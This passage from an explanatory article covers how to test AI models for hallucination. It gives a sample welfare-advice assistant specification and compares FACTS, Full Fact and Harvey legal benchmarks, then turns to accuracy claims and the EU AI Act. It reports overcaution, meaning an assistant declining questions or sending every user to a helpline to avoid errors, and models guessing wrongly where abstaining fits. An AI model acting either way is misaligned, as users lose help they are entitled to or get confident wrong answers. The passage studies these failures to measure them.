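| Unanswerable and false-premise questions | Whether the assistant goes along with a user's mistake |
| Recently changed facts | Answers that used to be true |
| Repeats and rewordings | Errors that appear only some of the time |
| Stated confidence compared with results | Whether users can rely on the assistant's own warnings |
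| Sampled audits after release | Problems nobody thought to test for |

Suppose someone in Glasgow asks how to claim Personal Independence Payment, and the assistant describes the English application form. Scotland has replaced that benefit with its own Adult Disability Payment. An audit could find this error but wouldn't show its cause. If the assistant answers correctly when given the Scottish guidance, the fault is in its search. If it answers correctly only when the user mentions Scotland twice, asking the question in different words will reveal the problem.

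Stated confidence is useful because a service can send doubtful answers to a person. Suppose 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong, and the assistant marks 100 answers as unsure. If 18 of the errors are among those 100, sending them to a person leaves 2 errors in the other 900 answers, or about 0.2%. If the errors are spread evenly, 18 remain in the 900, which is still 2%.

### A specification for an assistant that explains welfare entitlements

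A British advice charity, for example, might want to put such an assistant on its website. The limits below are illustrative, and another charity could reasonably choose different ones.

Most of the questions should come from real enquiries, with identifying details removed and subjects in proportion to how often people ask about them. Advisers write the rest, including questions with false premises, such as how to claim the Scottish Child Payment in Leeds. One adviser writes each reference answer and another checks it against the official guidance. They record the page and the date, and the reference answer expires when the page changes. This is tedious but necessary, because reference answers can be wrong, and *SimpleQA Verified* had to correct some that were.

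The charity then sorts errors by what could happen to someone who acted on them:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The person could lose a benefit or a home, or miss a deadline | Telling someone who qualifies that they can't claim |
| Serious | The person could lose time or money but recover it | Giving last year's payment rate |
| Minor | The error would not change what the person does | Giving the wrong year for a benefit's introduction |

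Each answer gets the severity class of its worst error. Omissions count as errors, so an answer that explains how to appeal but leaves out the deadline has a critical error.

| Test | Size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions, with full answers checked by claim | 1,300 questions | At most 2 answers with a critical error, and at most 28 with a critical or serious one |
| Questions on which the UK's nations differ | 300 each for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland | At most 1 answer with a critical error per nation |
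| Short questions on rates and deadlines, with search switched off | 500 questions | At most 10 wrong answers |
| Answers from a supplied guidance page | 300 answers | At most 3 with a critical or serious unsupported claim |
| False premises and missing information | 300 questions | The assistant notices the problem in at least 285 |
| Rules that changed in the past year | 150 questions | At most 1 outdated answer |
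| Repeats and rewordings | 200 questions, each asked ten times in five wordings | All ten answers correct for at least 190 questions |
| Stated confidence | The everyday answers marked "sure" | At most 1% with a critical or serious error |
| Willingness to answer | The everyday questions that official guidance settles | At least 90% answered |

The first pass mark comes from the claim of fewer than one critical error in 200 answers. By the rule of three, 600 answers without a critical error would be enough to support this claim. But allowing no critical errors would also reject many good assistants. An assistant with a true rate of one in 1,000 would have a 45% chance of failing. If two critical errors are allowed in 1,300 answers, that assistant passes about 86% of the time, while one with a true rate of one in 200 passes only about 4% of the time. The limit of 28 for critical and serious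 errors combined is about 2.2% of the answers, so a result within it shows with 95% confidence that the true combined rate is below 3%.

The separate tests for each nation are necessary because only about 3% of the UK's population lives in Northern Ireland. A proportionate sample would include about 40 questions from there, and even if the assistant made no critical errors on them, the upper limit on the true rate would be about 7%. With one critical error in 300 answers, the upper limit is about 1.6%. That is still weaker assurance than the UK-wide result gives, and the charity should publish both.

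Search is switched off for the short questions because searches sometimes find nothing, and the charity wants to know whether the assistant then says so or gives a payment rate from memory.

Two advisers should mark all the everyday answers independently, with a third settling disagreements. At ten minutes an answer, this will take the two advisers about 430 hours combined. An LLM can grade most of the other tests, as long as advisers check everything it flags and a random sample of what it passes. A good assistant will make too few critical errors to measure how many the grader misses, so the advisers should plant known errors in about 200 correct answers and count how many the grader catches. If the grader later takes over the everyday test and catches only 80% of critical errors, the charity will need about 1,600 answers instead of 1,300 for the same assurance.

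After release, advisers review 300 randomly chosen conversations a month, with users' consent. If they find critical errors in two or more, the charity suspends the assistant on the affected subjects and repeats the tests. If the true rate of critical errors rose to 1%, this rule would detect it in the first month about 80% of the time. At a true rate of 0.1%, it would cause a false alarm about once every 27 months.

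The charity should also repeat the whole suite when the developer changes the model, or when its own staff change the instructions, the search tool or the collection of guidance. After a change in the law, it needs to run only the test of changed rules, which will involve the most work each April, when most benefit rates go up. A full retest every six months would catch unannounced changes.

### How existing suites compare

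Google's FACTS suite is the well-known benchmark closest to a general test of factual accuracy. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines the document test described earlier with three others. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 short questions to answer from memory, FACTS Search has 1,884 that are hard to answer without searching, and FACTS Multimodal has about 1,500 about images. All models use the same search engine, so the results compare the models and not their search tools. The overall score is the average accuracy on the four parts.

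| Model | FACTS score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |

The scores of three models, all now old, show why a charity shouldn't choose an assistant by its average. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had almost the same average, but GPT-5 scored 14 points higher with search. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the three at keeping to a supplied document, although Gemini 3 Pro had a much higher average.

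The headline score also counts an abstention as an error, so it favours guessing, as plain accuracy did on SimpleQA. On the Parametric questions, o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5 mini (20.4% to 16.0%) even though it gave wrong answers to about 69% of them, compared with about 16% for GPT-5 mini. Cheng and colleagues also publish abstention rates and accuracy on attempted questions.

The graders are a bigger problem in the document test. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge whether the document supports everything in an answer, and the score averages their verdicts. Cheng and colleagues compared these verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers. The published rates imply that people accepted 252 of the answers and rejected 68. Gemini rejected 33 of the 68 bad answers, but also 42 of the good ones. GPT-5 rejected 46 of the bad answers and 69 of the good ones.

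If the graders make mistakes at the same rates on the leaderboard, an assistant whose answers were all fully supported would score about 78%, and one whose answers all contained something unsupported would score about 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% may therefore be close to the highest score possible with these graders. The error rates come from a small sample and may differ for newer models, but they suggest less room for improvement than the researchers' conclusion implies.

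FACTS covers three of the tests in the charity's suite fairly well: short questions, supplied documents and looking things up (through its search questions). It has no separate test of false premises, repeated questions or stated confidence. It also excludes changing facts by design, since reviewers removed any search question whose answer was likely to change within five years. Cheng and colleagues list fast-changing information among the gaps, and this gap is the most important one for the charity.

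Full Fact's five criteria fill several of these gaps. The timeliness criterion includes whether a chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be out of date, and the consistency criterion covers repeated and reworded questions. Full Fact applies all five to the same answers, which is efficient and shows how the faults occur together.

Full Fact's criteria are better than its sample of 22 questions, which is so small that even a perfect result would be compatible with an error rate of about 13%. Full Fact publishes the questions with its reference answers, so anyone can dispute the answers, but developers can also prepare for the questions. The charity could adopt most of Full Fact's criteria almost unchanged and apply them to many more questions.

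The strictest rule about errors is in a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, which tests whether AI agents can produce documents such as a memo on the risks in a company takeover. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, describe a takeover task with 57 criteria covering nine legal issues hidden in the files. The agent gets credit only if it meets all 57. They argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the deal.

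That rule penalises omissions but not necessarily inventions. A memo could meet every criterion and still describe a contract clause that doesn't exist. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore also checks each document against the task's source files. A hallucination is "material" if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and one material hallucination reduces the credit for the task to zero. The benchmark counts minor errors, but they don't affect the score.

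Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model in the top 15, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and got full credit on 8.9% of tasks. OpenAI's Astra for Law met 94.4% of the criteria, averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, and got full credit on 20.8% of tasks.

A second version of the benchmark suggests that the hallucination rule changes the ranking. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) also uses 120 private tasks from Harvey but grades only on the criteria, without the hallucination check. Meta's Wonder Full beat GPT-6.2 Astra 23.3% to 16.3% on that version, while GPT-6.2 Astra led 15.0% to 13.1% on the version with the check. The two versions also use different judges and tools, so the rule may not account for the whole reversal.

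With all-or-nothing grading, a single mistake in the answer key can make a whole task impossible to pass. Harvey has since removed 17 impossible criteria from the private tasks. If each was in a different task, no agent could have passed 17 of the 120 tasks.

The charity's specification adopts the distinction between material and minor errors. It doesn't use the all-or-nothing score as its only result, because that score combines omissions with inventions, and an adviser deciding what to fix needs to know which occurred.

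### New tests or new scoring?

Kalai and colleagues doubt that more hallucination tests will be enough to change how developers build models, because the main leaderboards rarely include such tests. They would rather add explicit penalties for wrong answers to the benchmarks already on those leaderboards.

We can use their own results to estimate how much difference one extra test would make. Their consistency check lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 7 points and raised its net score by 23. Suppose a developer averages ten benchmarks, nine scored by accuracy and one by net score, and the check has the same effect on all of them. The average falls by 4 points, so the developer rejects the check. With two net-score benchmarks the average still falls by 1 point, and with three it rises by 2. A dedicated test can therefore influence developers only if it carries enough weight in the average.

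The case for dedicated tests is that changing how a benchmark is scored doesn't change what its questions cover. A science exam that penalizes wrong answers can show whether a model abstains when it should on science questions, but not whether it cites pages that support its claims or whether its answers reflect an April change to a benefit rule. Results under new scoring also can't be compared with older ones, and the people who run each benchmark have to agree to the change.

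The two proposals mostly solve different problems. Kalai and colleagues want to change what developers reward, and the main benchmarks matter most for that purpose. The charity can't change those benchmarks and needs to know whether one assistant is good enough for one job, so it would need its own tests even if every leaderboard adopted penalties.

One intermediate option is to count a dedicated test towards a headline number, as Artificial Analysis does with AA-Omniscience. Another is to add a penalty for hallucination to a test of general work, as the new version of the Harvey benchmark does for legal work. The second option is probably better for professional tasks, because a developer can't improve the score by producing more complete documents that are full of made-up content.

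### Cost, practice and excessive caution

Running the models is usually the cheaper part of a test. At the costs Artificial Analysis lists, one run of the 120 legal tasks costs about $230 with GPT-6.2 Sol and $4,800 with Claude Fable 5.2, both at maximum effort. The legal tasks are long, so a welfare question should cost far less. The charity's main expense is the advisers' time, which at £30 an hour comes to about £13,000 for the everyday test alone.

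A charity can save money by running the automatic tests first and having the advisers assess only the assistants that pass. Charities that rely on the same guidance could also share the questions and the marking. Cutting the sample would save money too, but a smaller sample supports only a weaker claim. A stricter claim costs more to support. Showing that an assistant makes at most one critical error in 2,000 answers, rather than one in 200, would take about ten times as many answers.

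Repeated attempts make a pass less meaningful. An assistant with a true critical error rate of one in 200 has about a 4% chance of passing the everyday test by luck. If the charity adjusts the instructions ten times without improving anything, and retests with new questions each time, the chance of at least one pass is about 36%. Reusing the same questions is worse, because staff will write instructions that fix the errors they have seen. The charity should keep separate questions for development and allow one retake of the final test, with fresh questions.

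Keeping questions secret prevents developers from training on them but also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. The 17 impossible criteria were in Harvey's private set. Publishing half the questions, as Google does with FACTS Parametric, is a sensible compromise.

The charity also has to guard against an assistant that avoids errors by saying very little. One that sent every user to a helpline would stay within every error limit. The FACTS document test addresses this by counting a reply as inaccurate if it doesn't properly address the request. In one of its examples, a user asks why a company's revenue fell and the assistant replies only that the company faced challenges, which is not false but is useless to the user.

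The charity's requirement to answer at least 90% of settled questions has the same purpose. The charity should check the rate separately for each nation and each benefit, or the assistant could meet the target while declining nearly every question about Northern Ireland. It should also measure the rate with search switched on. GPT-5 mini declined 68% of the FACTS questions it had to answer from memory, but only 23% of those it could use search to answer. The questions were different, but a model that often declines to answer from memory may still answer most questions when it can search.

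### What companies may claim about accuracy

Texas has challenged Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records, over an advertised hallucination rate. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) announced an agreement on 18 September 2024 that resolved allegations that Pieces had made false and misleading statements about its products. According to Healthcare Dive, the company had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a reader would need the definitions of "critical" and "severe" to know what each claim added.

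By the rule of three, supporting a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors. Pieces had over 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. But at five minutes each, checking 300,000 of them would take 25,000 hours. If the rate instead referred to single claims, and a summary contained 30 of them, one in 100,000 would mean about one severe error in every 3,300 summaries.

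The settlement doesn't establish that the advertised rate was wrong. Texas called it "likely inaccurate", but no court ruled on it. Pieces denied any wrongdoing to the HIPAA Journal and said it believed its rate was accurate. It also said that the agreement would end after five years, and that the state could rescind it on request after one year. The settlement included no financial penalty.

The agreement's main requirement is modest. Pieces must either clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, as the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Clear definitions would have prevented much of the confusion, but they don't make a number accurate. Since the company can choose disclosure, it could comply without an independent check of the rate.

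Legal software companies have made similar claims. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes a review by Damien Charlotin, who also keeps the database of court cases. He found that most of the vendors had overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

Some advertising is now more specific. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* gives a rate of 0.03 material hallucinations per assignment and names the tester, the number of assignments and the definition, so readers can work out that the model made about four errors in 120 assignments, compared with about seven for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI correctly describes this as roughly half the rate, but with so few errors the difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also says the best model from another company scored 0.59, but the leaderboard lists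 Alibaba's Qwen4 Max at 0.36, though Artificial Analysis may have added it later.

The EU's AI Act will set accuracy requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the text given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, keep performance consistent throughout the system's life, and declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Recital 74, an explanatory passage reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, urges providers to give this information clearly and without misleading statements.

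Most uses of a general chatbot are not high-risk under the Act. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. An assistant that only explains the rules would probably fall outside that category, and the Act wouldn't cover a service used only in Britain.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefit decisions. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

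The regulation cites delayed technical standards as one reason for the postponement. Before the change, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, listed the European standard on accuracy and robustness as still in development. Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy or standard metric. It only directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Without a standard metric, one provider could declare its error rate over all questions and another its error rate over only the questions its system answered, and a buyer comparing the two could easily choose the less accurate system.
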